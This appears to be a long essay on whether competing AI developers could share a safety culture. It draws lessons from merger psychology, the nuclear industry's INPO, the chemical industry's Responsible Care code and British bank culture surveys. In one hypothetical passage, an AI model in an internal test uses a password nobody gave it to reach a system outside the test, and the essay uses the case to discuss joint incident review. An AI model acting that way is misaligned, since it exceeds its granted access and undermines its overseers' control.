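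AI developers resemble Hornsey and Hogg's students more than Gaertner's trios, because they have histories and staff who chose one company over another. A shared safety identity is most threatening to companies that distinguish themselves by safety. Anthropic, for example, presents itself as unusually careful. If every developer became "a safety company", Anthropic's staff would lose some of what makes them different, and might start to stress how much better their own version was. Mistral's staff, who take pride in open models, could feel a similar loss if the shared identity included a rule that responsible companies keep their weights closed.

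In a merger, one partner's staff may have to give up more of their old organisation than the other's. Van Knippenberg, van Knippenberg and colleagues surveyed staff in two merged organisations for *Organizational identification after a merger* (2002). Employees who had felt attached to their old organisation were more likely to feel attached to the new one, but this link was weaker among employees of the dominated partner. Employees who saw the two partners as more different identified less with the merged organisation, and this link was stronger among employees of the dominated partner. The likely reason is that staff of the dominant partner can go on in an organisation much like their old one. They may also take its ways as the standard for everybody, which psychologists call ingroup projection.

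Continuity matters in daily work as well as in names and logos. Ullrich, Wieseke and Van Dick (2005), in *Continuity and Change in Mergers and Acquisitions*, a case study of a German industrial merger, argued that mergers often fail partly because employees no longer feel that they are doing the same job. *They (Don't) Need Us*, a study of lower-status partners in mergers, links these employees' commitment, and their sense that the new group represents them, to whether the group needs what they bring. A small AI developer might therefore accept a common testing scheme more readily if the scheme included its own tests.

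*Caught in the undertow* (2025), a study of healthcare workers, describes a merged hospital where the head of the operating department rotated staff between the two sites so that they would get to know one another and adopt uniform practices for counting surgical items. The rotation strengthened the local cultures instead. The sites had already argued over matters as small as which brand of sponge to use, and staff still spoke of "we" and "they". Before the merger, one site had written a protocol to stop surgeons leaving items inside patients. Scrub nurses at the other site thought that managers had copied it over without properly involving them. Both groups wanted to prevent these errors, but they disagreed about whose practice to use.

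### A collective identity without full agreement

Organisations joining a larger group differ from individuals doing so because each organisation has to explain the new identity to its own members. Patvardhan, Gioia and Hamilton (2015), in *Weathering a meta-level identity crisis*, followed schools of information as they tried to establish a new academic field. Several of these schools had trained librarians for decades, while others had roots in computing or other subjects. Their staff were similarly mixed, so to study the schools' collective identity in *Intellectual Diversity and the Faculty Composition of iSchools*, Wiggins and Sawyer first had to classify the fields in which staff had taken their degrees.

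Patvardhan and colleagues found that as the schools worked out a shared identity for their field, each also had to reconsider its own, and the two levels of identity changed in response to each other. The process was contentious, always at risk of breaking down, and led to an identity crisis. The schools resolved the crisis without reaching what the researchers call a "consensual identity", in which everyone accepts the same account of who they are. They instead reached a "coherent identity", which means roughly that their different accounts fitted together well enough for them to act as one field.

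If the same is possible in AI, developers can think of themselves as a group without agreeing on one definition of safety. Anthropic could go on worrying most about catastrophic misuse and Cohere about insecure code in customers' products, provided that each recognised the other's concern as part of the same work. But the schools had a strong reason to persist, because a new field brings recognition to every school in it and one school's success seldom harms another's. The study also followed only one field, and a university department that keeps a different view of its subject puts nobody in danger. Developers that disagree about how dangerous a model can be and still be released have less room to hold together as a group without settling their differences.

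### One incident review, seen four ways

Suppose an AI model at one developer, during an internal test, uses a password nobody gave it to reach a system outside the test. The developer invites a rival to a joint review, and each company sends three engineers. The rival's engineers had a similar scare a few months earlier and told nobody outside their company. According to Gaertner and Dovidio's model, how candid the six engineers would be depends on how they see themselves. The predictions below extend the research, which measured ratings, votes and loyalty but not willingness to tell a competitor about a fault.

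If they see two separate groups, each trio will defend its company's conclusions, much as the competing trios in the laboratory explained only their own solutions. The hosts will present an account their managers have approved. The visitors will ask good questions but say nothing about their own scare, because admitting it would give the other side an advantage.

If the engineers see themselves as six separate individuals, they feel less loyalty to their employers and also less attachment to everyone else. In the laboratory, this arrangement led to the least pleasant discussions, rated 4.99 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.67 when participants were arranged as one group. A visitor who happens to trust one host might mention the scare over coffee, but then only two people would know about it, and that knowledge could be lost when either changed jobs.

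Participants in a joint review should be most candid if they see themselves as one group. Dovidio and Gaertner report that a common identity encourages people to help one another and to talk openly about themselves, and that this openness tends to be returned. The visiting reviewers would probably describe their own near miss, giving the review two cases to compare instead of one. Problems start when the reviewers return to their own organisations. Colleagues who did not take part may ask whose side they are on, and their new goodwill is towards five particular people rather than a whole organisation. The reviewers may also have agreed too easily, since members of a group tend to expect agreement.

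If the engineers see themselves as two groups on one team, they stay loyal to their employers and also think of themselves as incident reviewers. They would describe how the model got hold of the password and which alarm failed to sound, because reviewers owe one another that information. They would hold back how the model was trained, and nobody would take offence. According to the theory, goodwill spreads further in this case, because a host who has dealt with visitors as representatives of their company has some reason to think better of that company's other engineers too. The engineers would be less candid in the meeting, but their companies would be more candid with each other afterwards.

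This fourth way is the only one that rivals could sustain, but the engineers' employers would have to decide what reviewers may share and what they must keep to themselves. Otherwise each engineer would have to guess, and cautious ones would say little. Reason's point about trust and reporting inside a company also applies here. A shared identity may help engineers trust the other reviewers, but it would not protect them from a lawsuit or from their own managers.

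### From laboratories and mergers to lasting rivals

A merged firm has one management, which can order people to cooperate and reward them when they do. Pettigrew (1998), in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, lists the psychologist Gordon Allport's four conditions for contact between groups to work best: equal status in the situation, shared goals, cooperation, and the support of those in authority. A joint review could meet the first three for a week, but only the employers, who compete with each other, can supply the fourth. Pettigrew also warns that prejudiced people avoid contact, so studies may attribute existing goodwill to contact. Engineers who volunteer for a cross-company team, or who sign open letters alongside a rival's staff, probably already think of the industry as one community. Pettigrew adds, however, that friendships across groups have effects larger than this bias.

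The experiments also had lower stakes. Gaertner's students competed for a chance at $10, and Hornsey describes a long-standing concern that researchers were using groups that barely existed to explain serious conflict. Researchers responded by studying real social groups, and the theory's main predictions about status and power held up. That makes it more credible that status will matter among developers, and that smaller companies will resist a scheme designed around the habits of the largest. The finding doesn't show whether a common identity would survive when one company could take another's customers by releasing early.

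Rivals have an easier task than merging firms in one respect. A developer that joins a safety scheme keeps its name and management, and its staff keep the same jobs, so they should feel less threatened than the weaker partners in mergers did. But companies that stay separate also have less to bind them. In both the camp and the laboratory, people changed their view of the other group most clearly when neither side could get what it wanted alone. A developer can win customers, staff and investment without its rivals' help, but it sees only a few rare accidents itself and needs their help to learn about more. It can get that help only if it believes that the others will report their accidents too.

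## How did American nuclear utilities come to police one another?

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. By the end of that year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A few years later, INPO began to inspect their plants with teams that included staff from other utilities. Unlike the parts of a merged firm, these companies had no common management that could order them to help one another.

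### Hostages of each other

The utilities were not close before the accident. Officials remembered each one as an "island unto itself" or an "independent barony", according to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's history of how the industry reformed. Rees argues that the utilities united because the public and its politicians would not distinguish a careful utility from a careless one, so a second accident anywhere could close every plant. A company that ran its own reactor perfectly could still lose it through another company's mistake, and its only protection was to make sure the others improved.

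President Carter's commission on the accident pushed them the same way, telling the industry to set and police its own standards as well as calling for strict standards from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO opened two months later as a non-profit whose directors were mostly utility chief executives.

Financial risk added to the utilities' fear. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, counts 100 cancelled plants after the accident and no new licence for 32 years in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, although slower growth in electricity demand had already begun to cause cancellations. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, puts more weight on the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. He thinks the utilities had only just realised that they were insuring one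 another. The two motives are hard to separate, since both made a badly run plant in another state a financial risk to every owner.

### From event report to regulator

In 2010 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and its report describes in detail how INPO works. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

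The first element is shared information about what has gone wrong. When INPO learns something at one plant that others could use, it posts the lesson on a private website without naming the plant. It also sends operators confidential reports on serious incidents. A utility can therefore admit a fault to its peers without making it public. This extends the kind of reporting that Reason wanted inside a company to a whole industry.

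INPO inspects plants itself rather than relying on what they choose to report. Every two years, a team of about 20 people evaluates each site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are staff of other utilities who join for that inspection only. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies and look at how departments deal with one another. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to focus on satisfying them.

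An engineer on loan to INPO keeps her employer while temporarily joining the people who judge what counts as good operation. When she returns, she takes other plants' methods with her. INPO pays its permanent staff what the industry would pay them, so it does not lose its experts to the companies they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, an average of slightly under $1 million per reactor.

The team's work ends in a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and shows them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites get a 1 and 40 to 50 per cent a 2. Another 10 to 15 per cent, seven to ten sites, get a 3 or a 4, and a chief executive with a 4 has to explain it to the others there and then. At the dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO names only the sites with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared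 getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

Peer oversight can focus an executive's attention on nuclear plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, whose companies ran dozens of power plants, said he always knew how his two reactors were doing but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

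Poor grades also cost utilities money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they own jointly, can see the grades and charges higher premiums to sites with worse ones. It also requires policyholders to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and as of 2010 no utility had tried the alternative. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but a utility that left would risk losing its insurance.

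INPO also accredits the utilities' training programmes every two years. The NRC relies on that work, which a former NRC official describes as a delegation of the regulator's own authority. INPO and the NRC meet four times a year to discuss trends, and INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a particular plant. The peer pressure is private, but everyone involved knows it is backed by a regulator that can close a reactor.

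### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, withstood this pressure for three years. The best record of the dispute is a letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the utility's directors in January 1988. Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC and commented that it raised no new issues of substance.

INPO's evaluators found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's top two executives. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant the lowest grade. The executives were defensive, so Pate wrote them a special letter and then visited them in Philadelphia. He was worried by a mistake with the control rods in March 1986, because the operators had not learned about similar mistakes at other plants. The NRC fined the company $200,000 that June. In the autumn,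 INPO re-evaluated the plant, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Philadelphia Electric had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric, one for each shift, to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, without result, and then went to the NRC, which ordered Peach Bottom to shut down on 31 March 1987. The company's own investigation later collected allegations that nearly every control room operator had slept or been inattentive on duty in the months before the shutdown. One witness said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Others described video games, rubber-band fights and a crew laughing as they threw out a quality inspector.

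Over the next nine months INPO worked around the executives. It formed a panel from other utilities to advise on recovery, but the company sent its plan to the NRC without a proper review by the panel. Pate then briefed the directors' committee. In September the executives told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were at the plant, not at headquarters. The NRC chairman's spokesman said the chairman's response was the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from him, according to the Los Angeles Times in *The Nation* (1987). INPO graded the plant 5 again that month. When its team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

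In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but blamed headquarters. The company had disciplined operators and plant managers and nobody above them, and Pate warned that operators across the country would see them as scapegoats. He asked for copies to go to every director, the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, and other top executives also lost their jobs.

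The oil spill commission presents Peach Bottom as the story of how INPO won its authority, and the industry came to see it that way too. Pate's chronology supports a more modest claim. The commission says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for 15 months after receiving one. INPO then improved the grade during the period when operators were allegedly sleeping on shift. Contractors discovered the sleeping, and the NRC closed the plant. INPO's contribution came afterwards, when the NRC could have accepted a better-run control room under the same management. INPO insisted that the company itself was at fault and told everyone with power over it.

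### Navy habits and a common list

One of Philadelphia Electric's first steps was to put a veteran of the navy's nuclear programme in charge of Peach Bottom. Many utilities had already turned to the navy for expertise. They had come to nuclear power from coal and hydroelectric plants, and each utility had its own habits. The navy had run reactors in submarines since the 1950s under Admiral Hyman Rickover, known for his exacting standards. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine.

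The navy offered a way of thinking about responsibility. Philip Clark, who ran the company that then owned Three Mile Island, had served in the navy and drew on Rickover's philosophy. In an article that the American Nuclear Society reprinted in *Looking back at coverage of TMI*, he argued that a utility cannot delegate its responsibility for safety and that regulation does not reduce it. Officers in the navy's submarine safety programme also cultivate what they call chronic uneasiness, and they separate the people responsible for cost and schedule from those who certify safety. But a naval background did not guarantee safety, since the operators on duty during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had also come from the nuclear navy.

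INPO turned such habits into expectations for particular jobs, so that a shift supervisor at any plant could know what the role required. The industry and its regulator still described safety culture in different terms. INPO published eight principles in 2004, including that "trust permeates the organization", while the NRC's inspectors used a separate set of components. A plant had to match one set to the other before it could compare its own assessment with the regulator's.

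The industry asked the NRC for a shared vocabulary, and the two sides developed it in four public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013. The NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014) describes how panellists from the NRC, INPO and the industry's trade body grouped the existing terms and examples by theme. They began with nine traits from a 2011 NRC policy statement, added decision making as a tenth, and divided the ten into 40 attributes with examples of each.

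A visitor could look for most of the traits. In a plant with a "questioning attitude", people avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions. In an "environment for raising concerns", staff can report a safety problem without fear of retaliation. "Leadership safety values and actions" includes managers supporting people who stop work for safety reasons. "Continuous learning" includes reading other plants' reports on the assumption that the same thing "could happen here".

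Much of the list comes from failures at particular companies that became lessons for all of them. The NRC issued its first policy on conduct in control rooms in 1989 because of Peach Bottom, and its policy on raising concerns in 1996 after whistleblowers had faced retaliation at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. INPO wrote its 2004 principles in response to events at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

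The NRC added parts of the common wording to its reactor inspections in January 2014. One old passage about how a company defines and communicates its expectations on procedures became "Individuals follow processes, procedures, and work instructions." The regulator said that the changes were not substantial (NRC, 2014), and the method of judging plants stayed the same. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a frequent critic of the NRC, objected that the policy behind the list only states an expectation, and pointed out in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) that the NRC has never required plants to have a good safety culture. The common list helped people discuss safety in the same terms, but the sanctions came from elsewhere.

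### Better results, several explanations

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent in the three years before 2010. The oil spill commission reports that the industry also had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, though it gives no count, and that collective radiation accident rates have fallen sixfold since the 1980s.

Serious accidents are harder to use as evidence because they are rare. Wallace notes that American reactors had run for 400 reactor-years without a major event before 1979, which must have looked like proof of safety. They have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and no other core has melted. If the true rate had been one accident per 400 reactor-years, there would have been about ten more. A single accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but the record suggests that the plants became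 safer.

INPO's effect on plant performance is hard to isolate. Every American utility with a reactor joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the grades are secret, so independent researchers cannot check whether plants with poor ones have more trouble. The best attempt may be a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

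Stricter regulation could also explain the improvement. The NRC reformed itself after 1979, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* gives those reforms some of the credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to tougher enforcement after the accident and to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to find each plant's faults. It adds that Congress turned against this enforcement in the 1990s. Plants were still running above 90 per cent of capacity more than a decade later, so either the safety habits had lasted or output is a poor guide to safety.

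Owners' incentives changed as well. For most of INPO's first two decades, state regulators set electricity prices so that utilities could recover their costs. Several states then opened their power markets to competition. A reactor there earned money only while it ran, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought plants from owners that did not. These changes probably explain part of the later rise in output. They cannot explain gains before 1999, when the sales of plants began, and the MIT model predates them. For the first twenty years, the main possible explanations are INPO and the NRC. Their effects may not be separable even in principle, because INPO could point to the NRC whenever a company refused to listen.

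Output has a further weakness as a measure of safety. A plant that puts off an inspection also runs for longer.

### Davis-Besse

In early 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid and had been leaking through cracked nozzles since the mid-1990s. Only a thin steel lining still held the water in. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004).

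The warnings had been visible for years. In 1998 rust began to clog the plant's filters, and Lochbaum told Ideastream (2002) that boric acid crystals covered parts of the reactor vessel so thickly that staff could not see the metal. He was alarmed that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had not reported the earlier signs of corrosion to the NRC. FirstEnergy admitted that its staff knew the nozzles would crack eventually, but they expected the problem to appear elsewhere first because their plant was fairly new. Nuclear Engineering International reported the NRC's reply that the company had in practice believed it "can't happen".

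INPO existed to prevent this kind of failure, but shared reporting may even have encouraged it. Operators who hear about problems at every other plant can assume that a new problem will appear at an older plant first, giving them warning. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force concluded that the regulator, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up what they already knew, including two cases of similar corrosion in 1987.

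After Davis-Besse, INPO blamed its member's managers in a confidential report for putting production ahead of safety, and warned that the same might be true elsewhere, as Schaefer (2002) recounts in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*. The public learned this only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Davis-Besse does not prove that it cannot, since the NRC, which had no such tie, missed the same signs and then let the plant postpone its shutdown. But peers who share an industry's assumptions are badly placed to question them, and a regulator that trusts those peers may stop checking for itself.

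### Newcomers who have not joined

The NRC is relying more heavily on the industry's safety culture just as companies without that history enter the field. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by saying the culture is strong, and he told Camacho that INPO's examinations are far more intrusive than the NRC's. In April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors that belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join, and the other four gave no answer.

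The reactor developers that have not joined INPO have sensible reasons. INPO grew up around large conventional reactors, and Aalo wants to see first how the NRC will oversee very small ones. Many of these companies are also years from producing electricity. Insurers may yet push some of them to join, as Camacho suggests, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more developers. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, thinks newcomers see red tape because they have never had the benefits of membership. They also weren't in business when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. An accident at one of their small reactors would still threaten the large ones, just as the Fukushima accident in Japan set back American plans in 2011. INPO's existing members therefore have more reason to want the newcomers to join than the newcomers do.

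### The conditions

The startups show that the arrangement does not reproduce itself. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from nuclear power for consortia of AI developers, which would need to know what the utilities had in their favour. With one industry and no dropouts, nobody can say which of these conditions were indispensable:

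- Each utility believed that another's accident could cost it its own reactors, and it had just watched one happen.
- The utilities gave little away by helping one another. They sold electricity in separate territories when they founded INPO, and they used a small number of well-known designs. The head of the federal office that regulated offshore drilling doubted in 2010 that oil companies would open their rigs to rivals so readily.
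- There were few enough of them for the chief executives to meet in one room, and attendance was compulsory.
- The inspectors knew the work as well as the people they inspected, because many of them did the same work elsewhere.
- The grades were secret enough for people to speak frankly, but they reached those who could act on them, including other chief executives and the insurer. In the case of Peach Bottom, INPO also went to the company's directors.
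- INPO did not lobby. The oil industry's standard-setter, the American Petroleum Institute, did, and industry representatives told the oil spill commission that its safety standards had sunk to what almost any operator could already meet.
- The NRC could close a plant whatever the owner's peers thought. Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO's lowest grade for more than a year, but it could not ignore the order to shut down.

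## Do common codes change conduct when nobody outside checks?

The nuclear utilities policed one another under a regulator that could close a plant. American chemical companies tried something similar with much weaker outside enforcement. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed soon afterwards, and the public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

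### Responsible Care

Trade associations seldom regulate their own members. Jennifer Nash, who studied their environmental codes, found that they had done so only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or thought unsafe, such as chemicals. In October 1989 members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) ratified a code called Responsible Care, which the Canadian industry had introduced a few years earlier. The association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, and they had to adopt the code to stay. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, who studied the Canadian version, saw it as an attempt to fundamentally change corporate culture. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the code.

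American members promised to follow ten principles, such as making health, safety and the environment a priority in planning and promptly telling the public about hazards. Six sets of more detailed rules listed over 100 practices for running plants, preventing pollution, protecting workers, transporting chemicals, advising customers and planning with neighbours for emergencies. The rules specified practices but let each company choose its own results. For example, members had to achieve "ongoing reduction" of waste and emissions, but by no set amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

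Every year each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but never did so in the first decade. It offered slow members help instead, an approach one of its directors called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rivals may punish one another.

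*Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), a critical report on Responsible Care, quotes Robert Roland, a former president of the association, as saying that the industry wanted the public to track it, not trust it. Outsiders could at least track pollution. Since 1987, every sizeable plant had reported to the federal government how much it released of more than 200 toxic chemicals, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care.

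### What members emitted

King and Lenox used these reports to compare members with non-members. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and 130 of the companies were members in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

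Members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by only about 2. Members also improved more slowly on a second measure, which compared each company's progress with that of similar plants in the same year. That second result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the scheme had not helped than that it had done harm. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, or had already made the easy reductions. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

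A company might also join because it expects trouble in reducing its pollution, and a simple comparison would then make the scheme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias. An earlier version of their work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. If local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes the company more likely to join, Dow's Louisiana plant also enters the scheme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is then more likely to be an effect of membership. The method assumes that a technique Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't also make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana, which is open to doubt, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for it.

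Their final study covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, compared with equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions.

In 2002, the association responded to King and Lenox's findings by citing its reforms and the praise the scheme had won at a world summit in Johannesburg, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Neither point addressed members' emissions in the 1990s. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

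### Who joins, and why

If people judge chemical companies as a group, a better reputation for the industry helps all of them, including free riders, which benefit from the good name of a common scheme without meeting its requirements. Some free riders stay outside the scheme. In Lenox (2003), *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, these are mostly small companies, or companies that make few chemicals, whose absence hardly anyone notices. Others join but do little, and they gain more because they can also point to their membership.

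After an accident, a member of an industry code can tell a court that it followed the industry's accepted practice, so Lenox compares membership to insurance. This protection is most useful to companies with bad records. Insurance sold to anyone at the same price attracts the people most likely to claim, which economists call adverse selection. King and Lenox found signs of it in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. Companies that polluted more than similar companies, or worked in the dirtier branches of the industry, were more likely to be members in 1990. An insured company also has less reason to be careful, which might explain why members improved slowly after joining.

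Large companies, companies that concentrated on chemicals and companies with well-known names were also more likely to join. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. Companies such as Dow and DuPont lose so much when the industry has a bad reputation that they can gain by supporting a scheme in which others do nothing.

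These leaders did not bring the laggards into line, even though the association held thousands of meetings a year and considered embarrassment its best means of pressure. Disapproval works only on people who are known to have fallen short. INPO's president could embarrass a chief executive with a grade from inspectors who had spent two weeks at the plant, but in the chemical industry each chief executive signed his own company's assessment.

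### Fewer accidents and less shared blame

The code covered safety as well as pollution, and the evidence on safety favours it. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that, over the same years, 1988 to 2001, membership reduced the likelihood of accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. One estimate is a reduction of about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, or 69 per cent, and another is a reduction of less than one.

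The same scheme was associated with more pollution but fewer accidents over the same period. The most likely reason is that an explosion stops production and injures the company's own staff, while emissions within the legal limit cost it very little. Managers therefore had reason to use the safety advice whether or not anyone checked. King and Lenox tested two rival theories, one of which was that a code without penalties could work this way, by spreading good methods among companies that would profit from them. Their emissions data did not support that theory.

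The scheme also seems to have achieved its founders' main aim, which was to limit the harm that one company's accident did to the others. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other chemical companies' share prices more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up the scheme.

When investors sell shares in a whole industry after one company's accident, they are guessing that the other companies are just as dangerous or that stricter laws will follow. Responsible Care could have reassured them by making plants safer, by making politicians less inclined to act, or by giving companies a more convincing account of their safety. The accident figures make safer plants a more believable explanation than the pollution studies would suggest, but we can't tell from share prices which explanation is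 right.

King and Lenox think that what a group sets out to protect affects how it behaves. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish, and if they cheat there will be fewer fish. Chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation. A company that pollutes a river suffers only if people notice and blame it, so its trade association can help by changing public opinion without cleaning up the river. The chemical industry's association began in 1872, under another name, to protect its members from regulation that would hurt them. INPO, by contrast, did not lobby.

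### Outside certification

The association began to allow outside review in the 1990s. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describe a voluntary review, introduced in 1996, in which peers examined a company's management systems but did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would certify every member, at its headquarters and plants, and that members would report performance figures for publication. Certification started in 2005. All members had to complete it by the end of 2007, and they have to renew it every three years.

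Andrew King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a government report that says his work with Lenox contributed directly to improving the scheme. However, the improvement is hard to see in plants' emissions or accident records. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare enough that the second study could have missed a modest improvement, but the emissions study found no effect either.

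One reason may be that auditors were often checking things the law already required. Government rules covered 13 per cent of the scheme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. The other reason is that auditors certify that a company has a system for setting goals and measuring progress towards them, but the company still chooses the goals.

Outsiders can learn more from the published figures. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that auditors now visit nearly 1,200 plants. Since 2017 members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45 per cent, while those of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent. The council calls that rise minimal and notes that the number of plants reporting such emissions grew by 14 per cent. It deserves some credit for publishing the increase. Its *Celebrating 30 Years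 of Responsible Care* also claims that members are almost three times safer than the chemical industry overall. That may be true, but members differ from other companies in size and many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the scheme made them safer.

### A survey of British bankers

British banks tried to check their culture directly. Traders at several banks had submitted false figures to move LIBOR, an interest rate used in loans and other contracts around the world, and Barclays paid the first large fines in 2012. The chairmen of the biggest banks then asked Richard Lambert, a former editor of the Financial Times, to design a body to raise standards of behaviour across the industry. The Banking Standards Board opened in 2015. Banks and building societies joined voluntarily and funded it, and it had no power to punish them.

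The board's main tool was a yearly survey, which came to cover tens of thousands of staff. They rated how far they agreed with statements about their workplace, grouped under nine qualities that included honesty, openness and accountability. Each bank learned privately how it compared with the others, and the board published only the combined results. Most answers were favourable, but a sizeable minority of staff continued to say they would worry about the consequences for themselves if they raised a concern.

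Asking staff was a better test than a form signed by the chief executive, because staff would know if a policy existed only on paper. But their answers measured what they thought of their employers, and an employer that encouraged people to notice problems might get worse answers for a while. It would also have been hard to credit the board with any improvement, because a new regime came into force in March 2016 that let regulators hold named senior managers personally responsible for failures in their areas.

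In 2021 the board became the Financial Services Culture Board and opened its membership to the rest of the financial sector. It has since closed. A bank could leave whenever it decided the survey was no longer worth the subscription, whereas a nuclear utility that left INPO would have put its insurance at risk.

### What an outside check has to reach

Expulsion is about the strongest penalty a voluntary scheme has, and there is some evidence that it matters. Lenox describes a study in which he and Nash examined which companies joined four schemes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Members tended to be the dirtier companies in at least one scheme and the cleaner ones in another. The schemes that had avoided disproportionately attracting dirtier companies were those with a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox offers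 expulsion as a conjectured explanation, and four schemes are too few to rule out others. Because the study is about who joins, it also does not show whether the schemes improved their members' conduct.

King thinks successful schemes usually face outside pressure, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation, and have impartial checks on whether members comply. The chemical industry's experience after 2005 suggests the checks must also cover results. An auditor can correctly certify a company's management system in a year when its emissions rise. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer had kept its voluntary commitment to test a model and still not know whether the model was safe.

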